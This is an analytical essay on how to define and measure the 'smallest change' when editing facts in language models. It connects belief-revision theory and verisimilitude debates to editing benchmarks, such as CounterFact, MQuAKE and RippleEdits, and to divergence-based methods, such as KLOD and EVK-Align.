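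Tichý denied that Miller's two descriptions of the weather are equivalent. Raclavský sets out the argument in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*. For Tichý, a possible world assigns truth values to a particular set of basic conditions. Worlds in the first language assign them to hot, rainy and windy, while worlds in the second assign them to hot, minnesotan and arizonan, so the two languages have no worlds in common. Since a proposition is a function from worlds to truth values, they have no propositions in common either. We can introduce "minnesotan" into the first language by definition, but we should still count errors in the original terms, so the ranking of theories by closeness to the truth does not reverse.

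The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a geometrical version of this reply, associated with Graham Oddie. Two worlds are adjacent if they differ on only one basic condition. "Hot, rainy and windy" is adjacent to "cold, rainy and windy", but their supposed translations into the second language differ on all three conditions. If a world's identity depends partly on which worlds are adjacent to it, at least one of the two translations must be wrong.

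Miller can reject that premise, since the dispute is over whether adjacency belongs to the worlds or to our description of them. Raclavský also acknowledges the objection that the same air moves and the same drops fall whichever language we use. He answers that a translation must preserve how a sentence builds its proposition out of concepts, as well as the circumstances in which it is true.

Even if Tichý is right about meaning, his argument doesn't help with revision. If two forecasters use Dalal's operator with different bases and learn that it won't be hot, they will disagree about whether to take an umbrella. Tichý could say that they never believed the same proposition, but that gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

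### Metres and yards

Raclavský also defends a more relaxed position, on which closeness to the truth depends on a conceptual system and this dependence is not a problem. If two people measure their distance from the same object, one in metres and the other in yards, we expect different numbers and convert them to one unit before comparing them. Raclavský thinks we should likewise express two theories in the same basic concepts before comparing them. No system of concepts is privileged, so the values have to change when we switch systems.

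The analogy fails because converting metres to yards never changes which of two lengths is greater. Changing the basis can change which of two distances is greater, and the proof above shows that this is true of every distance measure except the drastic one. A better comparison is with distance by road and by air. One town may be nearer by road and another by air, and which counts as nearer depends on how we intend to travel.

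On this view, "the smallest change" makes sense once we have chosen the basic propositions, and that choice needs a reason, just as the choice between measuring distance by road and by air does. Two editors who choose different basic propositions can both be right that their own edit is the smaller one, but neither can claim that it is smaller whichever propositions are chosen.

### Quantities that translation preserves

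One could also measure something other than the number of true atoms. One proposal in the debate about scientific progress is to count the atomic sentences that someone knows, on the grounds that translation preserves this number under certain assumptions.

In revision, any quantity that depends only on the old beliefs, the news and the result, and that every translation preserves, must be the same whether the model keeps y or c. This is because one translation swaps the world where only Ben is Portuguese with the world where Ana and Ben are both Brazilian. It leaves the model's old beliefs and the news about Ana unchanged, but turns the revision that keeps y into the one that keeps c. For example, the number of worlds left open is 1 for both of these revisions and 2 for the forgetful revision, so it gives us a reason to avoid forgetting but none to prefer y to c.

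We could not distinguish the two revisions by knowledge alone, and would also have to consider, for example, whether the model learned Ben's citizenship separately or inferred it from Ana's.

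## Counting changed facts on an editing benchmark

Most people who edit language models ask the edited model a published list of questions, called a benchmark, and count the answers that changed. They don't discuss which propositions are basic. The count is a Hamming distance with questions in place of atoms, and it depends on the choice of questions just as Dalal's operator depends on the choice of atoms. The questions also cover only a small fraction of the facts in the model, and two of them may test the same fact.

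### Random questions and neighbours

ZsRE began as a question-answering dataset in 2017, and researchers adopted it for editing in 2021. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used 10,000 of its records. Each record contains a fact to insert, a rewording of it, and one unrelated fact that earlier researchers had picked at random from the rest of the dataset. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the edited model's accuracy on the unrelated facts.

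Accuracy on randomly chosen, unrelated facts barely changed after editing. GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 24.2% before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterward, depending on which of seven editing methods was used. Meng and colleagues concluded that this score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because damage is most likely on subjects close to the edited one, and random questions rarely concern those subjects.

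They therefore built a second list, CounterFact, from questions close to the edit. Each of its 21,919 records comes about as follows:

1. Take a true triple, such as Eiffel Tower, location, Paris.
2. Draw a false object of the same kind, say Rome. The edit will put the Eiffel Tower there.
3. Search Wikidata, a public database of triples, for other subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.
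4. Turn these into prompts and sample ten, the "neighbourhood prompts".

The edited model passes a neighbourhood prompt if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". The score is the share of prompts it passes. GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% before editing. After ordinary further training of one layer it scored 40.4%, although the same method had lowered its score by only one point on ZsRE. After editing with ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, it scored 75.4%. Later papers such as *AlphaEdit* (2024) kept the comparison of two answers.

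If the edit to Ana's citizenship were a record in CounterFact, Ben could be one of the neighbours, because he is Portuguese too. The list would then contain y but not c, and the model would pass by keeping Ben Portuguese. That is the wrong result if they are teammates, but the search in step 3 finds everyone who shares the answer, regardless of why they share it.

### Questions whose answers should change

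Neighbourhood prompts only penalise change. Two benchmarks from 2023 also test whether the model draws the consequences of an edit.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE* from chains of two to four Wikidata triples, in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next. They kept only chains in which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact. They used ChatGPT to write three versions of a question about each whole chain, then replaced one or more objects with false ones and followed the altered chain to find the new answer. This gave 9,218 cases, and they added 1,868 based on real changes to Wikidata between 2021 and 2023. A case counts as correct if the model answers any of the three versions correctly. On a subset of 3,000 cases, GPT-J answered 40.5% correctly before editing. After editing with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads an edit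 over several layers, it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions correctly.

One of the cases makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, in place of Andrew Stanton, who worked for Pixar. A second edit moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The test question asks which city is home to the headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator, and the expected answer is Beijing. This assumes that Watt still works for the university. The edit could instead preserve the fact that *WALL-E*'s creator worked for Pixar, which would make Pixar Watt's employer. This is the choice between y and c again, and Zhong and colleagues settle it by treating Wikidata's triples as basic and anything composed from them as derived. That is usually right for real updates. When Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as prime minister,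 for example, Sunak's wife stays the same. It is less obviously right for invented facts, because someone who created a Pixar film probably did work for Pixar.

RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) present in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tests for both wanted and unwanted changes. The abstract gives its size as 5,000 edits, but the breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata and 2,000 false facts. Each edit has 19 to 27 test queries on average, all about facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. They fall under six criteria:

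- logical consequences of the new fact, such as that siblings are siblings of each other;
- combinations of the new fact with facts about its object;
- combinations of the new fact with facts about other subjects;
- other names for the same subject;
- preservation of earlier objects where a relation allows several, as when someone gains a sibling and keeps the old ones;
- preservation of other facts about the subject that don't depend on the edited relation.

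The model writes up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answer counts as correct if it includes any name of the right object. Cohen and colleagues use only queries that the model answered correctly before the edit. Logical consequences remained a problem two years later, when *ChainEdit* (2025) identified them as the hardest category.

On the last criterion, a model that kept everything would score 100%. GPT-2 XL scored 37.6% after editing with ROME, which had lowered its CounterFact score by less than three points. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the scoring rules differ. But CounterFact's questions concern other subjects, while these concern other facts about the edited subject. ROME seems to preserve what the model knows about other subjects, such as the Louvre, much better than the rest of what it knows about the edited one, such as the Eiffel Tower.

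### One edit, three lists

For Ana and Ben, which edit is smaller depends on the list. Once Ana is Brazilian, the edit can remove c (that they are compatriots) or y (that Ben is Portuguese). The table gives the number of changed facts in each case.

| Facts on the list | Giving up c | Giving up y |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1 | 2 |
| x, c | 2 | 1 |
| x, y, c | 2 | 2 |

Locality scores leave out the edited fact itself. That lowers every number in the table by one and doesn't affect which edit is smaller.

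Listing all three facts turns a clear preference into a tie, even though c adds no information to a list that already contains x and y, which determine it. A fourth question, whether Ben has the same nationality as Ana, would make giving up c the larger change, by 3 to 2. If the fourth question were a rewording of the one about Ben's citizenship, giving up y would be the larger change instead. In general, giving up c is the smaller change exactly when the questions about c have less total weight than the questions about y. Asking a question twice has the same effect as doubling its weight. Aravanis and colleagues obtained any ranking they liked from Dalal's rule by adding atoms, and a benchmark designer could in principle do the same by adding questions.

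Removing redundant questions doesn't help. Neither {x, y} nor {x, c} contains any redundancy, and they give opposite results.

Real benchmarks contain such weights too, though researchers seldom discuss them. In the recent part of RippleEdits, each edit has an average of 11.7 queries that combine it with facts about its object, but only 0.6 that check whether the model retains earlier objects. The overall score weights all six criteria equally, so one query about earlier objects counts roughly twenty times as much as one combination query. Pooling all the queries would be just as defensible and would make combination queries by far the largest part of the score.

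Researchers also count MQuAKE's questions in several ways. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports accuracy both per case and per question. If one correct answer is enough for a case to count, a model that answers only one of the three versions of the question in every case scores 100% by cases and 33% by questions. *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter score that also requires every intermediate answer to be correct. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives separate figures for the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question. Separate figures don't have to be weighted against each other, but they don't provide a ranking of two edits if each is better on a different figure.

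### When has an answer changed?

An answer often has several tokens, and there are two common ways to test it. In free generation, the model receives only the question and continues from its own output. In teacher forcing, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and checks whether each answer token is the model's most likely next token, given the correct tokens before it.

Suppose a model gives Mike's workplace as the Illinois Institute of Technology before an edit and as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after it. In free generation, its answer is now wrong. If each word is one token, supplied-token scoring will probably still mark three of the four tokens as correct, lowering the score by only a quarter, because a model given "Illinois" is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

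*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares supplied tokens with free generation on reliability, the share of edits that succeed, with the rest of the set-up unchanged. Free generation lowered reliability for every method, and most for the weakest methods. The paper's explanation is that supplied tokens prevent an early mistake from causing later ones. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core part of its evaluation for the same reason.

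But free generation requires someone to decide which texts count as the same answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of ZsRE's unrelated questions. Its answers agreed with the listed ones in only about 33% of cases, as judged by another language model. Even in those cases, it produced the exact listed string only 0.5% of the time. Supplied-token scoring gave 40.6% when the model had learned the answer and 37.6% when it hadn't, so the score hardly depends on the knowledge it is supposed to measure. CounterFact's comparison of two answers is too lenient. On a version of that dataset, the unedited model passed 81.2% of the comparisons about facts it hadn't learned.

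Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, which includes a penalty for disturbing other knowledge, and varied the strength of the penalty by a factor of 10,000. On ZsRE, supplied-token accuracy stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, always above the unedited model's 38.5%, as if editing had slightly improved its knowledge of unrelated facts. But the share of prompts whose most likely next token was the same as before editing fell from 82.6% under the strongest penalty to 29.4% under the weakest.

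That share is also a count, but it compares the model's output with its own earlier output instead of the answers in the dataset. This seems closer to what an editor means by leaving the rest unchanged. However, it may exaggerate the damage, because a different first token can introduce the same answer in other words.

### Changes that leave the top answer in place

Suppose an edit to Ana's citizenship lowers the model's probability of "Portuguese" for Ben from 90% to 50% and raises its probability of "Brazilian" from 5% to 45%. The count is zero because Ben's top answer hasn't changed, but the model will now call him Brazilian almost half the time if it samples its answers. For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues also reported the average difference between the two probabilities, which would show this change but not a rise in the probability of a third answer.

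*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reports changes of both kinds. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, merely mentioning the Louvre could make the model output the claim that Obama was born in Rome. It also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely.

They responded with a new list, CounterFact+, which puts the edited fact in front of each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They also introduced a new score, the average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the unedited and the edited model. It covers every possible token and is zero if the probabilities are identical. The table gives their results for GPT-J. The third method, FT-L, continues training one layer while limiting how far each parameter may move.

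| Method | Passed, CounterFact | Passed, CounterFact+ | Divergence, CounterFact (millionths) | Divergence, CounterFact+ (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.92 | 9.9 |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The divergence measures something that the count misses. On the original prompts, MEMIT's pass rate is only three points higher than those of the other two methods, but its divergence is less than a third of theirs.

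MEMIT makes the smallest change on CounterFact, but FT-L does on CounterFact+, which adds one sentence to each prompt. The share of prompts passed is enough to show this reversal, without the divergence. Editing doesn't account for the whole drop in pass rates, since the unedited model also does worse with the extra sentence, but it drops by only 20 points, compared with 42 for MEMIT and 46 for ROME. The pass rates for GPT-2 XL reverse in the same way, though MEMIT keeps a narrow lead there on divergence. FT-L isn't the better method overall, because its edits carry over less well to reworded prompts.

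### Which changes does an edit require?

To count unwanted changes, one must first decide which changes are wanted. Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for 54 relations. For each one, they listed the relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new facts. The list for "mother", for example, includes siblings, aunts and uncles. Facts about the subject must stay the same if their relation isn't on the list.

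Suppose "compatriot of" were one of the 54 relations. If the designers listed it as dependent on citizenship, their rule would combine Ana's new citizenship with Ben's unchanged one, and the answer that the two are no longer compatriots would count as correct. If they didn't list it as dependent, the same answer would count as damage.

Cohen and colleagues also define the "severity" of an edit as the number of facts it should change. An edit that places Rome in France is severe because it affects the country of the Colosseum and many other facts, while one that gives the musician Prince another sibling is not. But severity is also a count of triples, so the Rome edit becomes more severe if someone adds more of the city's monuments to the database.

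They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect, so their benchmark leaves out distant ones, such as whether Poland's population stays the same after an edit to the capital of France. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that side effects arise mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations, which may not match what people regard as related. If that is true, a list based on human knowledge will miss some of the damage, because an edit can change facts that people consider unrelated to it.

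Some required changes are also hard to determine by hand. Hase and colleagues imagine telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should change the probability that the species is venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts might reasonably disagree. If their estimates fall into two groups, the average represents neither group. The same problem arises with edits that require no expertise but leave many possible worlds open.

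Even the facts that an edit should leave alone don't always have one right answer. Hase and colleagues point out that CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", although a web search lists 13 professions for him. ZsRE labels the claim that Los Angeles is known for its food as false.

### The case for a fixed, public list

Someone who compares editing methods can reply that a list can be useful even if it isn't the right one. If everyone uses the same questions and scoring rule, nobody can pick the questions that suit their own method, and others can check the result. Economists use a consumer price index in much the same way. The basket of goods is a choice, and a different basket would give a different inflation rate, but a fixed basket still lets us compare one year with another.

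This reply is partly right, but the lists are less fixed than it implies. Cohen and colleagues test each method only on edits that succeeded with it, so two methods may be tested on different questions. Zhong and colleagues replaced their subset of 3,000 cases in September 2024 because some of its edits conflicted, so scores from before and after that date are based on different lists. New benchmarks also keep appearing. Liu and colleagues mention UniEdit and ThinkEval, both from 2025, though they say most evaluation work still focuses on the edited knowledge rather than on what the edit should leave unchanged.

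A comparison on one list may also fail to hold on another. Liu and colleagues tested ten methods on both CounterFact and ZsRE, and compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.98 for the share of successful edits but 0.28 for locality, scored by whether the model gives the exact listed answer. Several of the methods had almost the same locality score, so small differences could easily change their order. Still, there is little reason to expect that the method that changes the fewest facts on CounterFact will also change the fewest on ZsRE, let alone among the facts a user wants to protect.

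## Measuring change by the model's output probabilities

Counting changed answers misses any change that leaves the top answer in place. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reported alongside their counts, detects these changes because it compares whole probability distributions. It also gives the same result whichever propositions we treat as basic, provided we have one distribution over possible worlds before the edit and another after it. Language models don't provide such a distribution, and the methods that do without one require choices much like choosing which propositions are basic.

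### Why translation leaves the divergence unchanged

Let P(w) be the probability of world w before the edit and Q(w) its probability afterwards. The divergence from new to old is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) ln(Q(w) / P(w)),

where the sum runs over all worlds. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. This version weights each world by its new probability. The divergence from old to new, D(P‖Q), weights each world by its old probability and usually gives a different number.

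The formula contains no atoms. Translating into another basis changes the description of each world but leaves both of its probabilities the same, so the sum has the same terms, perhaps in a different order.

This is consistent with the proof that only the drastic distance is the same in every basis, because that proof covered distances computed only from the descriptions of two worlds, and the divergence also uses probabilities. If the model gives probability 1 to one world before the edit and to one world after it, the divergence is 0 when the worlds are the same and infinite when they differ, which is the drastic distance with infinity in place of 1. Any finer distinction has to come from the small probabilities that the old distribution gives to worlds other than the most likely one.

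### Conditioning on the new fact

Suppose the edit must make a proposition A certain. Then Q gives probability only to worlds where A is true. For such a world, P(w) = P(A) · P(w | A), where P(w | A) is its old probability given A. Substituting this into the formula gives

D(Q‖P) = ln(1 / P(A)) + D(Q‖P(· | A)).

The logarithm is the same for every candidate Q. The remaining divergence is zero if Q is the old distribution conditioned on A, and positive otherwise. The smallest change is therefore to give zero probability to the worlds where A is false and scale up the probabilities of the others by a common factor. The size of this change, ln(1 / P(A)), depends only on how improbable the new fact was.

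Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove a minimal-change result for edits that don't make a proposition certain. They count a proposition as believed if its probability is at least λ, a threshold above one half. To make an agent believe A, they raise A's probability to exactly λ, or change nothing if it is already λ or more. They raise it by Jeffrey conditioning, which multiplies the probabilities of all worlds where A is true by one factor and those of all other worlds by another. Of all distributions that give A probability λ, the new distribution has the least divergence from it to the old one.

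Like KL divergence, the sum of the absolute differences between old and new probabilities stays the same under translation from one basis to another. But Flaminio and colleagues point out that this sum can't single out one revision. Every distribution that raises the probability of A to λ without lowering the probability of any world where A is true, or raising that of any world where A is false, has the same sum, 2(λ − P(A)).

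The smallest change in probabilities can also conflict with the AGM theory's idea of a cautious revision. Under postulate R2, news compatible with the old beliefs should remove none of them. In a counterexample from the same paper, four worlds have probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8, and λ is 7/8, so the agent believes that the actual world is one of the last three. It then learns that the actual world is one of the first two, which is compatible with that belief. Raising the probability of the news to 7/8 lowers the probability of the old belief from 7/8 to 17/24, so the agent no longer holds it.

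### Ana and Ben with probabilities

Suppose the model gives the four worlds of our example the probabilities in the second column below. The edit makes it certain that Ana isn't Portuguese. The last two columns show the same edit with the probabilities of the bottom two worlds swapped.

| World | Before | After | Before, swapped | After, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Portuguese | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
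| Ana Portuguese, Ben Brazilian | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ana Brazilian, Ben Portuguese | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Both Brazilian | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

In the original case, the probability that Ben is Portuguese falls from 0.92 to 0.25, so the model gives up y and keeps c, the belief that the two are compatriots. After the swap, it keeps y and gives up c. The size of the change is ln(1 / 0.08), or 2.53 nats, in both cases. These results are the same whether we describe the worlds by x and y or by x and c.

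The result of an edit now depends on the prior, meaning the distribution before the edit, as it previously depended on the basis. With a threshold of 0.7 for belief, the model has the same beliefs before the edit in both cases, namely x, y and c. Abe and Bob also held the same beliefs about the steel vote and revised them differently. The two cases here differ in whether the model assigns an unlikely world a probability of 0.02 or 0.06.

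This is an improvement because the prior comes from the model, whereas the basis depends on who is describing it. But the method needs an informative prior. The only distribution that every translation leaves unchanged gives all worlds the same probability, and conditioning it leaves Ben's citizenship at 50–50, just as the forgetful revision does. The result also depends on ratios between small probabilities, which may be poor evidence of how facts are connected. This problem is worst for invented facts. Jeong and colleagues found that very low probabilities before the edit are far more common for CounterFact's invented answers than for ZsRE's answers.

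### From worlds to prompts

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token after a given text. Its distributions after "Ben's nationality is" and after "Are Ana and Ben compatriots?" are separate, and they are not guaranteed to be consistent with a single distribution over worlds. If we tried to build one by asking about Ana, appending the answer, asking about Ben and multiplying the probabilities, the result might depend on whom we asked about first.

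Researchers therefore choose a reference set, a collection of prompts or texts, and average the divergence over it. This changes which edit counts as smallest. If the set contains the questions about Ben and about compatriots, an edit that leaves the probabilities of both answers unchanged has the least possible divergence, zero. The edited model would then be certain that Ana is Brazilian, 92% confident that Ben is Portuguese and 96% confident that they are compatriots. No distribution over worlds fits these numbers, because once Ana is Brazilian, exactly one of the other two claims is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1.

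We could also require the edited answers to be consistent. If q is the new probability that Ben is Portuguese, the new probability that the two are compatriots is then 1 − q. The table shows which q gives the least average divergence.

| Reference set | Direction | Probability that Ben is Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| The four worlds (conditioning) | new to old | 0.25 |
| One question about Ben, one about compatriots | new to old | 0.41 |
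| One question about Ben, one about compatriots | old to new | 0.48 |
| Two questions about Ben, one about compatriots | old to new | 0.63 |
| One question about Ben, two about compatriots | old to new | 0.33 |

When we measure from old to new, the best q is a weighted average of 0.92, the old probability that Ben is Portuguese, and 0.04, the old probability that Ana and Ben aren't compatriots. Those two statements are equivalent once Ana is Brazilian. Adding a second question about Ben, even one that only rewords the first, shifts the average towards 0.92. Repeated questions affect benchmark counts in the same way.

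The old answers contain enough information for conditioning. If they are consistent, the probabilities of x, y and c (0.92, 0.92 and 0.96) determine the probabilities of all four worlds. But averaging over prompts doesn't combine the answers to recover those probabilities.

Real results vary with the reference set as well, as the reversal between CounterFact and CounterFact+ showed.

### KLOD's three terms

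Researchers can also use the divergence to make an edit, by adding it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Jeong and colleagues' method, KLOD, continues training one weight matrix in one layer, using a loss with three terms.

The usual loss for such training is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct next token in the new answer. It keeps falling until p reaches 1, and it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. KLOD replaces it with

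max(0, logit(0.85) − logit(p)), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If "Rome" starts with a probability of 0.04, this term is 4.91. It reaches zero at 0.85 and stops pushing the probability up, much as Flaminio and colleagues stop at λ. KLOD applies the threshold to each token of the answer separately. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.73, their geometric mean is just over 0.85, so a threshold on their average log-probability would already be met. KLOD keeps raising the probability of the second token.

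The next term concerns all the other tokens at the same position. KLOD removes the new answer's token, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and penalises the divergence from old to new between the rescaled distributions. The chain rule for divergence shows why this is a natural choice. Let p and q be the new token's probability before and after the edit, and let P′ and Q′ be the rescaled distributions. Then

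D(P‖Q) = [p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))] + (1 − p) D(P′‖Q′).

Once we have chosen q, the part in brackets is fixed, so the total is smallest when D(P′‖Q′) is zero, which means the other tokens keep their old proportions. This update is Jeffrey conditioning with tokens in place of worlds. Swapping old and new in the formula gives the same result for the opposite direction.

KLOD penalises D(P′‖Q′) but not the bracketed part, which would grow as the edit succeeded, so penalising it would work against the edit. When Jeong and colleagues penalised the full divergence instead, in a version without the third term, locality on CounterFact fell from 41.30 to 32.90.

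Suppose a model prompted for the location of the Eiffel Tower assigns a probability of 0.90 to Paris, 0.06 to Lyon and 0.04 to Rome, and an edit raises Rome to 0.85. The table compares three ways of dividing the remaining 0.15. Its last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that averages the divergences of the old and new distributions from their midpoint. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this divergence to compare answers to unrelated prompts before and after an edit.

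| Remaining probability | Paris | Lyon | Old to new | New to old | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old proportions kept | 0.141 | 0.009 | 1.66 | 2.32 | 0.39 |
| Nearly all to Paris | 0.150 | one in a billion | 2.56 | 2.33 | 0.40 |
| Split equally | 0.075 | 0.075 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 0.43 |

Keeping the old proportions is best on all three measures, but real edits rarely keep them exactly, and the measures rank the other two options differently. Measuring from old to new heavily penalises the near-disappearance of Lyon, an answer the model used to give 6% of the time. Measuring from new to old barely penalises it, because Lyon has almost no weight in the new distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions. In this example it ranks the two options the same way as measuring from new to old, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer that ranking.

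KLOD's third term covers the prompt. As the model processes a prompt, it predicts each word from the ones before it, for example "Tower" after "The Eiffel". The edit should not change these predictions, so KLOD penalises any divergence in them, again measured from old to new. This term has a weight of 1.2 in the loss, compared with 0.6 for the term covering the other tokens.

All three terms use a very narrow reference set, consisting only of the edited prompts and their new answers. It does not include the Louvre or any other neighbour of the edited fact. The effect still extended to unrelated prompts, where the average divergence at the answer was 1.1 nats after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 10.1 for LocFT-BF, which uses the ordinary loss. These averages give every token equal weight, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. For other parts of the comparison,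 Jeong and colleagues also report figures that give each prompt equal weight.

### Several wordings of one answer

The invariance of KL divergence holds for a fixed set of outcomes, but it does not determine which outcomes to distinguish. Suppose a model answers a question about Ben with "Portuguese" 60% of the time, "from Portugal" 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. If an edit swaps the first two probabilities, the divergence is 0.21 nats when we treat the two wordings as separate outcomes and zero when we merge them into one.

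Merging outcomes never increases the divergence, but it can change which of two edits is smaller. Suppose another edit keeps the two wordings in proportion but lowers their combined probability from 90% to 82.5%. Its divergence from old to new is 0.02 nats, with or without merging. This makes it the smaller edit if the wordings are counted separately, but the larger one if they are merged into a single answer. Merging seems closer to what an editor cares about, but it requires deciding which wordings express the same proposition. That can depend on context, since "from Lisbon" implies Portuguese citizenship in most conversations but not all.

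This also affects KLOD's term for the other tokens. Suppose the model completes "Ana comes from" with "Portugal" at 0.90, "Brazil" at 0.03 and "Rio" at 0.01, and the edit raises "Brazil" to 0.85. Minimizing divergence over tokens keeps the other tokens in proportion to one another, which lowers "Rio" to 0.0015 even though it is now a more plausible answer than before. Minimizing divergence over propositions treats "Brazil" and "Rio" as a single outcome, and raising that outcome to 0.85 raises "Rio" to 0.21.

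In practice, researchers merge only minor variations. In a free-response test, Jeong and colleagues ignored differences in capitalization, punctuation, articles and spacing, but they still counted a correct answer in different words as wrong.

### Adding noise to the prompts

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to measure change without being limited to a written list of prompts. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who varied the strength of MEMIT's penalty.) A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, before processing it. The researchers take a prompt from CounterFact and add random noise to the embeddings of its subject, its relation or the whole prompt. The resulting input is close to the original but usually corresponds to no text. They give the same noisy input to the model before and after editing.

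Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, contains 6,000 such inputs made from 2,000 prompts. Its main score, embedding stability, compares the two models' internal vectors at the last token rather than their output probabilities. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors, and 100 means that they point in the same direction. A companion score does the same for ordinary text. After 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had nearly equal embedding stability, at 83.30 and 83.67, although AlphaEdit had been well ahead on CounterFact's written neighbourhood prompts, with 77.24 to MEMIT's 70.11.

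EVK-Align adds a penalty to existing editing methods, equal to the KL divergence from the old model's output distribution to the new model's on noisy versions of the edited prompt. To save computation, Liu and colleagues compare only the old model's most probable tokens, 10 at first and 50 later, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The new answer could therefore spread to nearby inputs without penalty if it wasn't among those tokens. In the Eiffel Tower example, if we compared only Paris and Lyon, the penalty would be zero even if Rome rose to 0.85, as long as the other two kept their proportions.

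The gains from adding EVK-Align to AlphaEdit are consistent but small:

| Model | Neighbourhood prompts | Reworded prompts | Embedding stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 70.08 → 72.31 | 95.10 → 94.05 | 67.70 → 69.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 77.24 → 80.04 | 91.80 → 90.35 | 83.30 → 84.43 |
| GPT-J | 78.64 → 80.52 | 95.50 → 94.35 | 87.13 → 88.15 |

On ZsRE, accuracy on unrelated questions changed by less than half a point for every model.

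Adding noise avoids the need to write more questions, but someone still has to choose its strength and where to add it. In separate tests on Llama3-8B, reducing the strength from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the score on neighbourhood prompts from 77.65 to 80.32. The stronger noise protected real neighbours less well, perhaps because it produces inputs that have little to do with any fact. Adding equally strong noise in every direction also assumes that equal distances between embeddings are equally important, which nobody has shown.

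### Does penalising drift suppress the consequences too?

In a distribution over worlds, the smallest change includes the consequences of the new fact. Conditioning on Ana's new citizenship lowers the probability that Ben is Portuguese because both facts belong to the same distribution. A penalty on separate prompts works against such changes, because if the question about Ben is in the reference set, the penalty counts any change in the model's answer as drift, even if the new fact requires it.

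KLOD and EVK-Align show a mild version of this effect on rewordings of the edited prompt, where the new answer should appear. When Jeong and colleagues quadrupled the weight on preserving the other tokens, locality rose from 35.33 to 47.42, while accuracy on reworded prompts fell from 48.23 to 45.07. Making EVK-Align's penalty ten times stronger raised the score on neighbourhood prompts from 78.34 to 80.47 and lowered the score on rewordings from 90.40 to 89.35. These losses seem acceptable given the gains. But reworded prompts test only the edited fact itself, so neither result measures what happens to facts that follow from it.

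Chen and colleagues provide some evidence about consequences, but not for a method with a divergence penalty. They tested AlphaEdit, which limits its parameter changes to protect existing knowledge, on four models. On UniEdit, a large benchmark drawn from Wikidata, its locality was between 97 and 99. On MQuAKE's chained questions, the right tokens were among the edited models' top five predictions about 24% of the time, compared with 24% to 26% for the unedited models. AlphaEdit installed more than 90% of the edited facts but had almost no effect on the questions that depended on them.

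Low drift and correct consequences can go together, however. Chen and colleagues' own method, IBKE, trains a separate editor on example edits, along with questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should stay the same. Trained on UniEdit alone, it scored between 48% and 56% on the chained questions. With 512 extra examples from each of the other three benchmarks, including MQuAKE, it scored between 89% and 95%, while its locality on UniEdit stayed above 95. These results suggest that an editor can learn from examples which changes to allow, in which case the examples determine what counts as unwanted change. They don't show that the same edits were both local and complete, because the chained-question and locality scores come from different benchmarks.

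We could instead record the old model's probabilities with "Ana is Brazilian" at the start of each prompt, and measure the edited model's divergence from those. A shift in Ben's answer would then add nothing to the measured divergence if the added sentence caused the same shift in the old model. This comes closer to conditioning, but it relies on the old model to draw the right conclusions from a sentence in its prompt. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that even the unedited model did worse on unrelated questions when an edited fact came before them, which is a reason for caution.

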